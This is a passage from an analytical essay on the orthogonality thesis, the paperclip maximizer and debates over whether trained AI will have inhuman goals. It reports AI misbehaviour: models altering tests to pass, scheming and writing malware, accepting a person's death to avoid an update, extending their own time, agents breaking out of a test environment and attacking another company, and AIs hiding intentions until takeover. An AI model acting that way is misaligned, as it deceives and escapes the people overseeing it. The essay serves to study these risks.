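Cooper ran two informal polls. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Someone pointed out that respondents might have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 respondents chose answers about theoretical possibility. But an early comment had called the absence of any statistical relationship "clearly false", which presumably discouraged later respondents from choosing that answer. Cooper emphasizes that the samples were small. His best guess is that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis think it asserts that intelligence and final goals are independent.

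That range could mean anything from a minority misunderstanding the thesis to most people misunderstanding it. The difference between the polls is more informative than either result, because it suggests that many people had no settled idea of what the thesis meant. In an explainer on the same forum, for example, calebp merges the two readings. He describes intelligence and motivation as not dependent on each other, and in the next sentence says that very intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, as if this were the same point.

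Neither poll tests for a motte-and-bailey argument, which requires someone to use the bold claim and then retreat from it. Cooper's evidence for that comes from his own conversations. When he expressed doubts about the *level* of risk from AI, several effective altruists responded by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes on a graph. This didn't address his doubts, because he hadn't said that AI was bound to be good. A critic on LessWrong, a forum used by many people interested in AI safety, described similar exchanges, in which somebody suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal instead of something like paperclips, and other people reply "but orthogonality thesis!" The person the critic was talking to found this plausible but suggested collecting one or two real examples.

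Cooper later added three recent statements of uneven quality to his essay. The best is from a paper by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues comparing the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods with that of AI safety. They call an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom, who argued only that its goals *could* be almost anything. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a scenario associated with Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an AI designs better and better versions of itself. He says that its aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. This is a likelihood claim, but the passage Cooper quotes does not derive it from orthogonality. Cooper couldn't remember whether the claim came from Bostrom's book or was MacAskill's interpretation.

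The last is a comment by Miles, who asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space if we have no specific reason to. Cooper takes this as the independence reading of the thesis. But Miles also relies on a further argument, that few possible goals are good, so he isn't inferring likelihood from mere possibility. That further argument may fail, since developers aiming at the target might be the kind of specific reason he asks for.

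### Cars, and Yudkowsky's four points

One commenter on Cooper's essay, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argued that people could in principle give cars any goals, but that this has almost no bearing on what goals cars will have. An engineer could program a self-driving car to head for the nearest river, for instance. To predict where self-driving cars will go, we would look at what manufacturers want, what customers will pay for and how well the software works.

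The comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers a probability from the orthogonality thesis. It is less reassuring about AI, because manufacturers can test a car, recall it and fix the fault. The two sides disagree partly about whether developers would have that much control over a superintelligence.

The commenter's target was a text that Yudkowsky (2016) wrote for Caplan, who had asked why people find some imagined disasters so much more frightening than others. Yudkowsky replied with four numbered points and asked which of them Caplan denied:

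1. The orthogonality thesis is true, and AIs are "not automatically nice".
2. Instrumental convergence is true. This is the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. An AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't hate people, but it could use their atoms. It would also want to gain resources, and to seem friendly until it was almost certain of victory.
3. AI might become far more capable than it is now, possibly very fast.
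4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem, because advanced AI is not automatically nice, "by default does things we regard as harmful", and will have ways of becoming very powerful.

The commenter objected that this shows only that AI will not necessarily be aligned. Alignment could still be easy, they argued, and developers will obviously try to achieve it because they don't want to die. Another reader pointed out that just after the list, Yudkowsky gives "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult. The commenter admitted they hadn't seen them.

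The further reasons are mostly analogies. A rocket undergoes much greater stresses than a bridge, so the care that is enough for a bridge isn't enough for a rocket. Yudkowsky thinks superhuman intelligence would similarly strain methods that work well for weaker systems. Engineers who send a probe to Neptune must get the design right the first time, because they can repair the software remotely only while the antenna works. Cryptographers have to assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for weaknesses, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal might look for loopholes in its own safeguards. Developers also have immediate incentives to make today's systems work, but not to solve the harder problem in advance.

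These reasons could support a claim about likelihood, since they concern the methods and incentives of real developers. But Yudkowsky presents them as reasons why "the above problem" is hard to solve, which assumes he has already shown that there is a problem. Point 4 doesn't follow from the first three, which establish at most that a paperclip-making AI could exist, that it would be dangerous if it did, and that it might become very powerful. None of them is a reason to think developers will build anything like it "by default".

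In the comments on Cooper's essay, one reader argued that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together imply that a *random* AI is probably not aligned. Instrumental convergence does make more goals dangerous, since even an AI that only wanted to calculate pi could use everybody's resources. It might make nine goals in ten disastrous instead of two in ten. But developers don't choose goals at random, so the chance of disaster also depends on how often their methods produce each goal. Another reader took "by default" to mean business as usual, without any concerted effort to prevent catastrophe. This reading is closer to what Yudkowsky needs, but it requires evidence about what developers usually do and what sort of AI results.

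Caplan (2016) noticed the gap six years before Cooper's essay, when he asked for a premise about the *chance* of dangerously un-nice AIs. He agreed with point 2 but rejected point 4. A reader of his post gave each of the four points a probability of 50% and multiplied them to get about 6%, partly because point 4 could fail even if the earlier points were true. Another reader thought point 2 seemed to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident. This inference also slides from possible to likely, because point 2 is about what a paperclip-making AI would do, not how easily somebody might build one.

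One reason Yudkowsky suggested for Caplan's lack of worry was that Caplan might think AIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximizer were improbable unless governments made them on purpose. Yudkowsky was therefore treating the probability as something they might disagree about. If he had been making a motte-and-bailey argument, he could have replied that he had only said AIs *might* be un-nice, which Caplan had already accepted. The exchange is good evidence that his four points are missing a step, but not that he retreated to the possibility claim.

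### How far the charge holds

Some defenders think that critics attack arguments nobody made. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, a video response, says that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticizes do not appear in Bostrom's book or in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI will advance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a hostile 2018 review of Bostrom's book, gives this defense some support. It accuses Bostrom of equivocating on the word "intelligence", as Müller and Cannon later accused the risk argument of doing. But it reconstructs his case with a separate premise that a superintelligence would *likely* use its power in ways that conflict with human values, which Bostrom defends over two chapters. On this reconstruction, he doesn't simply infer the likelihood from the possibility.

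Garfinkel accepts both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as people usually state them. But he thinks they fall far short of establishing a high level of risk, although many presentations seemed to treat them as almost enough. Someone who discussed this with him online replied that any argument for AI risk needs both ideas, plus a reason to think the orthogonality thesis applies to the methods developers actually use. In this person's view, the early mistake was to treat a vague first picture as the whole argument. Both think the theses are true but insufficient, and they differ mainly over how harshly to judge people who relied on the theses alone.

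Cooper said in the comments that he was making no claim about experts, most of whom he expected to pay the thesis little attention. He was worried about the much larger number of people who decide where to donate, what to fund or which career to choose. One commenter doubted that such people saw orthogonality as *the* reason to worry about AI, and had never come across that view. Another reader then said they had believed, until reading the essay, that it was the main reason researchers were concerned. A third had never thought about the difference between there being no known law connecting intelligence to goals and there being almost no correlation between them. So at least some readers were confused, though nobody has measured how common the confusion is.

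The fallacy also appears in a few published sentences, including the citation of Bostrom for "essentially arbitrary" goals, Armstrong's remark about shortcuts and Yudkowsky's "by default". But the case for AI risk does not depend entirely on it. Yudkowsky ends his text by listing discoveries that would prove his forecast wrong, including that making AI friendly is far easier than it looks. If he had inferred the danger from the orthogonality thesis alone, that discovery would not affect his forecast, because the thesis is true whether alignment is easy or hard.

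## The paperclip maximizer as illustration and as prediction

The paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is the best-known example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal. People use it to argue that such a mind could exist, to explain how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, and to predict what AI developers will build. These uses need different evidence, and the objection that nobody would build such a thing counts only against the prediction.

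### From paperclips to squiggles

The example dates from March 11, 2003, when Yudkowsky posted a message to the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for futurists, about intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He remarked that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral outlook. The remark concerns what an intelligent mind could want, not how an AI would come to want it.

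In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) writes that it seems "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Just before this, he describes a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt, and he finds nothing implausible about that either. Both examples illustrate that artificial minds need not share human motives, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that either is more likely than the other.

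Later in the paper, he instead uses the example to describe how such a machine might come to exist. He warns that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and that the result could be a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He doesn't estimate how likely the mistake is.

In Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI manages a factory with the final goal of maximizing paperclip production. It converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The AI pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it, and the trouble is that this goal has no limit. In a later interview, Bostrom added that the factory's owner is very pleased at first, because the AI runs the factory better as it gets smarter. Eventually it is smart enough to recognize that it could make even more paperclips by taking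 control away from humans. He said almost any other goal could replace paperclips in the story.

Yudkowsky thinks the factory version misses the point, and he explained why in a podcast with the writer Sam Harris. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization Yudkowsky co-founded, transcribed it as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He recalled somebody asking what right we have to constrain things smarter than us, since whatever they create will be worthwhile. He remembered answering that an AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum was a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. He believed he had thought of the example before Bostrom, but wasn't certain.

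In the interview, Yudkowsky says the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come from a research lab, not from a paperclip factory that spontaneously wakes up. He also says the people at Google "are not dumb enough" to tell an AI to make paperclips. He worries that developers will try to give an AI a sensible goal, fail because it is technically difficult, and get something random and worthless. This explains where the goal comes from, which his 2003 remark about infinite paperclips does not.

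The wiki of the forum LessWrong has also changed its account of the example. In September 2020, LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* explained that paperclips made a good illustration because the goal was "very unlikely to be implemented" and aroused little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. By April 2023, LessWrong had renamed the page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, after microscopic squiggles shaped like paperclips. The editors added that many people had thought the story was about outer alignment failure, in which humans give an AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky had since said that he meant inner alignment failure, in which humans give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that seems completely arbitrary to us.

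The editors were unsure about the example's history. According to the revision log of Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, they first credited the example to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. They also stopped presenting inner alignment failure as simply "the originally intended lesson" and attributed that account to Yudkowsky.

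The new name brings the example closer to a prediction. A factory owner might ask for too many paperclips, but nobody would ask for molecular squiggles, so an AI that wanted them must have acquired the goal by accident. Yudkowsky fears that this will happen.

### What would refute each use

Picturing a paperclip maximizer doesn't prove that one is possible, since people can also picture a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky therefore argues to Harris that how many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and so is which plan would produce a very large number. A system that repeatedly searches for such plans and carries out the best one it finds is already a paperclip maximizer, and it needs no opinion about what is good.

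Harris replied that factual questions guide people too, because he thinks moral questions are factual questions about what happens to conscious creatures. Yudkowsky answered that humans are built to care about such facts, whereas a paperclip maximizer would respond only to facts about paperclips. Given his argument, it is hard to see which fact could lead the machine to abandon its goal. But the argument doesn't settle Christiano's question of whether such a system could be as efficient as other minds with the same resources.

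To refute the claim that a paperclip maximizer could exist, a critic would have to show that every superintelligence would abandon such a goal, or that no mind devoted to one could be superintelligent. Evidence about most minds would not be enough. Yudkowsky himself told Harris that making humans smarter does affect their values, and that he slightly objected to the word "orthogonality" for this reason.

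The factory story illustrates a conditional claim that if a very powerful AI pursues an ordinary goal without limit, it will harm people as a side effect. The reason is instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate wiki entry updated in October 2025, lists this among the ideas that the example illustrates. LessWrong applies the same reasoning to an AI that vaporizes all humans to eliminate cancer, and to one that turns all available matter into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers.

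A critic could refute the conditional claim by showing that a powerful AI with an ordinary goal would stop in time, perhaps because it would treat its makers' obvious intentions as part of the goal, or because people would always be able to switch it off. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, without causing harm. This counts against anyone who expected disaster from *any* AI that worked on the problem. But it doesn't refute the conditional claim, which is about a very powerful AI that pursues its goal without limit, because an AI can help with a proof without being that powerful or pursuing its goal that way.

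The objection that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer also fails to refute the conditional claim, because paperclips are only an example, and the goal could instead be a cure for cancer or a mathematical proof. A critic might make the broader objection that nobody would give a powerful AI *any* unlimited goal. If this prediction about developers is correct, the conditional claim will never apply to a real machine, but it will still be true.

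The paperclip maximizer is a poor literal prediction, and critics can fairly object that nobody would choose to build one. Yudkowsky agrees that no serious lab will ask for paperclips. He makes a broader prediction, that developers will aim at something sensible and get something as worthless as paperclips. To rule that out, a critic has to argue that nobody would build such an AI *by accident*, which depends on how well training works. Evidence that training reliably gives capable systems the intended goals would refute his prediction. Yudkowsky needs evidence too, because developers could often miss their target and still get something close to what they intended.

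The conversation with Harris includes an exchange of the kind Cooper complained about. Harris said that the physicist David Deutsch thinks people could build an AI that destroys them, but that they would have to be so stupid to do it that it is incredibly unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that his own view was true "as a matter of computer science" and started defending the orthogonality thesis. That would answer somebody who thinks a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't exist, but Harris had just explained that this wasn't Deutsch's doubt. Yudkowsky had called his remarks a preamble, and had already mentioned that giving an AI a particular goal is technically difficult, which is relevant to how likely the disaster is. But a listener could easily think the thesis was his answer to Deutsch.

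### Heylighen's objection

Critics have some reason to treat the example as a prediction. The LessWrong page on the paperclip maximizer concludes from it that an AGI "not specifically programmed to be benevolent" will be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. The page also used to state flatly that human values don't emerge spontaneously in a generic optimization process. According to the Alignment Forum log, an editor later changed this to "seem unlikely to" and added a footnote allowing that some form of moral realism might hold in practice. The new wording is more careful, but it still makes a claim about likelihood, which an imaginary machine can't support.

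The most recent critic is Francis Heylighen, whose paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* appeared in August 2026. He asks what would happen if someone prompted a large language model to "design a system that maximizes paperclip production". The model would use what it knew about materials and machinery to produce a sensible plan. Heylighen thinks that even if it could discover a molecular technique for turning biological tissue into paperclips, it would never suggest using human flesh. A language model continues a text in ways that are plausible given what people have written, and he puts the probability of this continuation at zero. He jokingly makes an exception for a model that has read commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

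He is right that the literal story fits these systems badly. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can infer, without being told, that a request for paperclips isn't a request to kill people. Developers now build their most capable systems by training language models, so this is a good reason not to expect an AI that carries out a simple order with no common sense.

Defenders can reply that Heylighen tested a different kind of machine, since his model helps somebody design a factory, while Bostrom's AI has its own goal of making paperclips. A person who would never suggest murder in a business plan might still commit one for reasons of their own, and a model's answer to a prompt is similarly limited evidence of what it would do when pursuing a goal. Heylighen answers that language models have no goals of their own, only those their users give them. If he is right, Yudkowsky's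 accident can't happen to a language model, but his answer is a claim about what training produces, and the paperclip prompt doesn't establish it.

Plausibility also rules out bizarre methods more reliably than cruel ones. Heylighen himself imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for incriminating evidence with which to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks guardrails that train the model to refuse such things can prevent this. But blackmail is common in human writing, so it could be a very plausible continuation. In a real case from 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on hacking tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. Hundreds of agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can choose harmful methods nobody asked for, though it doesn't show that any agent had a final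 goal like making paperclips.

Heylighen also considers a "misguided company" that forces an AI to maximize one quantity and ignore everything else. He expects the AI to exploit loopholes and get a high score without doing what people wanted, and he compares this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and could no longer eat. So he largely accepts the warning about unlimited goals, but he thinks such an AI would be too incompetent to wipe out humanity.

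His reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible events matter to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game has roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has no such limit, so an AI trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would then have to consider the side effects of each solution, such as the risk of rust from replacing wood with metal to avoid termites. Heylighen argues that people and language models cope because their many values draw their attention to what is relevant, and that an AI obsessed with one goal would lose this advantage.

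If this argument worked, it would refute the illustration as well as the prediction, because a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be impossible. But chess programs pursue a single goal better than any human, without examining every possible game. Heylighen could answer that rules of thumb for chess don't carry over to the rest of the world. Even so, an AI could learn that termites eat wood and that rust weakens metal without caring about either for its own sake. Yudkowsky's maximizer only has to prefer, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it could be dangerous without removing every obstacle. The frame problem rules out a perfect maximizer, but Heylighen would need a further argument to show that a single-minded AI must be less capable than people.

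### Whether the story makes disaster seem likelier

A vivid story can make an event feel more likely without giving any reason to expect it. Each detail that makes the paperclip story easier to picture also makes it less likely to come true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first superintelligence will have a worthless goal, and that this chance is split equally among a thousand such goals, one of which is making paperclips. The chance of a paperclip maximizer is then only 0.01%.

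It is unclear whether the example has influenced people in this way, and it may have had the opposite effect. Paperclips are funny, and a reader who is sure that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer may dismiss the whole worry as silly. Given the numbers above, that reader would be right about the paperclips but would overlook nearly all of the 10%.

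## The view that inhuman goals are the default outcome

Some people think disaster is likely unless developers find much better methods. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the preferences of a mature AI will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how developers train it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, in *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the same year.

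Neither forecast follows from the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with one objective or another. Yudkowsky says in his reference entry that the thesis leaves open whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip-making AI or a nice one. People who expect inhuman goals give three further reasons: simple goals are easier to install than human values, human minds fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and good behavior in training fits many different goals.

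### Goals that are easy to write

Bostrom thought an AI that counted sand would be easier to create than one with human values. His claim makes most sense if a programmer has to write the goal in code. A short program can check whether a machine has calculated the digits of pi correctly, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether it has made people's lives better. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes what might go wrong if programmers tried to write such a program. An AI with the goal of making us smile could paralyze our faces into permanent smiles. If its programmers told it to leave our facial muscles alone, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

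Programmers might still take the trouble to write a harder goal. Bostrom's answer in the book is that someone who mainly wanted to get an AI working quickly, and didn't much care what it did, would choose a goal that was easy to code and easy for the machine to learn. That may be true of some people in a hurry, but facts about which minds are possible can't establish it.

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a review of the book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that examples like the smiling faces count only against simplistic ways of building AI, in which programmers supply an explicit formula to maximize. An AI might instead absorb complicated human values by interacting with people. Training a language model is closer to what Goertzel had in mind, since nobody writes the final goal in code. Things that are hard to define can be easy to learn from examples.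 No programmer could define a cat precisely enough for a computer, but software learned to recognize cats from photographs. However, an AI can learn what people value without coming to value it.

MIRI now thinks developers' inability to choose an AI's goals is a more fundamental problem than the risk that they will choose badly. It says they are extremely far from having that ability, so they aren't on track to cause a catastrophe by choosing the wrong goal. If so, they couldn't reliably make a trained system care about counting sand either, and Bostrom's comparison of that goal with human values is little help in predicting what such a system will want.

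Part of his argument does carry over. Developers still choose what to reward, and they are tempted to reward whatever is easy to measure. It is easier to check whether a program passes its tests than whether it is any good. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got code through tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that training had given the model a preference for passing tests by any means, though they aren't sure. But even that preference is much closer to what Anthropic wanted than a goal like counting sand.

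Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Bostrom about which goals are easy to install. They think the only preferences that are disproportionately easy to instill by training are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". Evidence that AIs acquire strange and complicated motives would therefore support their view but not Bostrom's prediction of simple ones.

### The space of possible minds

Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be, had nearly identical brains. In the space of all possible minds, they would be close neighbors in one small cluster of humans. He also quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to the same things they were.

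These examples are a good reason not to assume that an AI will share our motives. Yudkowsky stresses that "AI" refers to every possible design outside the human cluster, not to one kind of mind with its own typical desires. So far, the argument supports only the orthogonality thesis.

A claim about likelihood also requires that most goals are bad and that developers have little control over which one they get. MIRI makes the first point explicitly. It compares the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose, and says that not knowing the details is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call caring about humans in the right way "a narrow target".

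Goertzel had already heard this argument from people at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. They liked to say that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds almost surely wouldn't care about humans. Goertzel agreed that it quite possibly wouldn't, but replied that a mind "engineered and taught by humans is not random", and neither are any later minds it designs.

Goertzel is right that the number of possible goals doesn't determine the odds of a bad one, which depend on how often the developers' method produces each kind of goal. (Whether possible goals can be meaningfully counted is a separate question.) But a method can be far from random and still be biased toward bad goals, so his reply doesn't show that the risk is low.

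In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss experiments in which Claude sometimes tried to protect its own harmlessness and sometimes acted harmfully. Because the results are mixed, they think the best prediction is still that a model's preferences will come from a "default sea" of possible preferences, almost all of which would mean extinction if a superintelligence pursued them. This is reasonable only if we know almost nothing about which preferences a trained model will end up with. One reason to think we know more is that training on human writing plausibly gives a model many human-like concepts early on, as Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*

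Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress who can learn to imitate the drunks in a bar without getting drunk herself. They are right that imitating people doesn't require sharing their motives. But the comparison doesn't show that the imitator's own motives are alien, since the actress is human. To find out what goals a model has, one has to look at how training shapes it.

### Many motives, one behavior

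In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colors, rather than caring about red barns. They think it would most likely end up with a mixture of such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn during training, so they earn the same reward. If the AI became much more intelligent, it might find better ways to get bright colors or approving looks than painting barns.

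The same thing happens when someone tries to identify a formula from a few of its values. The formulas *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) agree when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, so nobody could tell them apart from those values alone. At *x* = 3 they give 3 and 9, and at *x* = 10 they give 10 and 730. Developers can likewise check an AI's behavior only in the situations they put it in, and a superintelligence could create very different ones.

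MIRI argues that developers can't get around this by looking inside the system, because they "grow" modern AIs instead of designing them. Developers choose a learning procedure and the data, and the procedure adjusts a vast collection of numbers that nobody fully understands. MIRI's main analogy is human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who like junk food. MIRI also describes a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat people. The tiger associates certain actions with the whip but doesn't share the trainer's desire to survive. A slightly smarter tiger would realize that killing the trainer would end the whippings.

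An AI that learns exactly what its training rewards could also be a problem. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues that if slaveholders trained an AI by rewarding the answers they liked, it would learn to defend slavery. Harms thinks an AI that truly cared about people's interests would sometimes have to reject their preferences, and that training on human approval discourages this.

The barn example shows that training leaves several motives open, but not that a bad one is likely. Infinitely many curves pass through three points on the line *y* = *x*, but someone connecting them with a ruler will draw that line every time. Training methods also favor some solutions over others, so the likelihood of a bad goal depends on whether they favor the goals developers intend. MIRI says that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, finds simple solutions that are just good enough and then builds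 on them. But a motive that is simple for a network to represent may or may not be the one its developers intended, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't help to settle which.

### Developers who aim at good goals

Developers know that an AI can behave well for the wrong reasons, and they try to prevent this. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that this makes training very different from evolution. No one was steering evolution to stop people from using birth control, whereas developers aim for friendly motives, train AIs in a variety of environments and can punish any attempt to harm people. He thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will avoid catastrophic misalignment.

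Bentham's Bulldog combines a 70% chance that ordinary training works with four other estimates. He gives a 10% chance that nobody will ever build superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that better methods will work if ordinary training doesn't, a 60% chance that people will shut down a misaligned AI after a narrow escape, and a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity. The chance that everything goes wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%, which he still considers insanely high. If ordinary training had only a 30% chance of working, the same calculation would give about 6%. So even someone who thinks bad goals are the default result of training needs further premises to put the risk near 90%.

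Harms objects that the blogger counts some reasons for hope twice. For example, he lists steering an AI's motives with reinforcement learning among the better methods, even though those methods matter only if such training has already failed. Harms also replies to the main argument that an AI has to attempt something in training before anyone can punish it for it, and he doubts that developers were giving models much training of any kind against taking over the world. He adds that AIs become harder to fool with a simulated opportunity as they get smarter, and that developers can't train for technologies nobody has invented. He imagines a person who has become a digital copy and edited their own mind to want to do nothing but accounting, and argues that almost nothing in a language model's training would prepare it to deal with such a being.

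An AI might not need specific training for such cases if it had learned to respect people in general. But Harms warns that bad lessons can generalize too. In most training tasks, an AI that runs out of time or computing power is less likely to succeed, so it might learn to want resources for their own sake. He concedes that intelligent designers help because they can check an AI, anticipate problems and adapt, but he doubts that AI companies will be careful enough. He later added that much of his reply may miss the point if the blogger meant current training methods in general, not just training on human feedback.

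In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is a significant chance of extinction. He is much less certain of it than they are, partly because developers might design a superintelligence to be humble and cautious.

The two sides also disagree about what developers can learn from testing. MIRI thinks that watching an AI when it has no chance of taking over tells us very little about what it would do if it had one, just as we can't find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game. In the comments on *The Problem*, one reader answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reader argued that any two situations differ, so MIRI has to explain why this difference would make safety methods fail. The reader agreed that it would be a serious problem if AIs were already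 working against their developers, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

Another commenter replied with invented numbers. Suppose 24 things change when an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, and 12 of them cause visible problems in weaker systems. If careful people anticipate six more, six surprises remain, and one could be enough to cause failure. This is a good argument against being confident of success, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is, because that depends on how many surprises there really are and how many of them would be fatal.

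### Whether the case is testable

The sharpest criticism of the book comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they object that Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about the results of current training methods without offering a theory that anyone could test on current models. The chapter with the book's main argument contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, but almost no empirical research.

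There is more evidence in the book's supplement. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI which deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger motives will usually behave alike, so we should look at unusual cases. They list six:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine of ten models in an Anthropic test were willing to let a person die, or acted as if they were, in order to avoid an update.
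- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, praised Hitler.
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

They think this is just what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives".

Barnett and colleagues reply that every one of these behaviors is human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was a person. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", and the behaviors are about what one would expect from a system that learned from human writing. But it isn't very reassuring, because, as a reader of their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be disastrous. The supplement also includes stranger cases that the essay doesn't discuss, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them.

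The critics also think Yudkowsky and Soares could explain away any good behavior by an AI. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. We would still be foolish to suspect the coworker without specific evidence, so we can't infer a bad motive just because many bad motives would fit. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison their colleagues. Nobody knows that much about superintelligent AIs, so the comparison doesn't show that we should trust them.

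Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss an AI's friendliness as weak evidence because developers trained it to seem friendly, but they count its failures in favor of their theory. This difference is partly justified, because one failure can show that training didn't instill exactly the intended goal, while no number of successes can prove that it did. But a failure may show only that the goal is slightly off. An AI that flatters people has a defect, but it would take a further argument to show that a more intelligent version would kill them.

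Other readers defended the book by saying that some dangerous behaviors may not appear until AIs are very capable, so it is silly to reject a logical argument for lack of experiments. This defense works if the argument is valid and its premises are well supported. But one premise is about what training does, and experiments on current models can test at least part of it.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a study in which researchers trained models to write flawed code, and the models also started calling themselves Nazis. This suggests that an AI's bad traits are connected and that its good ones may be too, so training it to behave well in one respect might improve it in others. They call the result only slightly good news. They doubt that what the AI has learned to treat as "good" would still look good to us if a superintelligence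 pursued it to the limit, or that developers could make an AI care only about this "good".

Yudkowsky and Soares also propose an experiment to find out whether Claude tries to protect its goals or just imitates the AIs it has read about. Researchers could put it in a situation where protecting its goals required a strategy that no science-fiction story would include. This would test whether Claude has goals that it protects, but not whether those goals are good. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore willing to learn from evidence about current models, but they don't say which results would make them think a superintelligence would probably be safe.

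Harms comes closer to a testable prediction. Bentham's Bulldog had argued that if training made AIs dangerous by default, we should already see them thinking seriously about taking over. Harms replies that training wouldn't reward such thoughts, since they couldn't lead to anything, and that current models know too little about their situation to come up with them. He does expect AIs to try to gain power or avoid shutdown in small ways, as when an AI system from the company Sakana altered its own environment to give itself more time. He expects the first real thoughts of takeover to sound kind, such as wanting to reach more people in order to help them. This last prediction would be hard to test, since a harmless AI might want the same thing.

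Harms also says that a non-expert who reads the book and ends up as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has probably made a mistake. Their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any, and a short introductory book can't convey all of that experience.

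## The view that slightly wrong goals are dangerous enough

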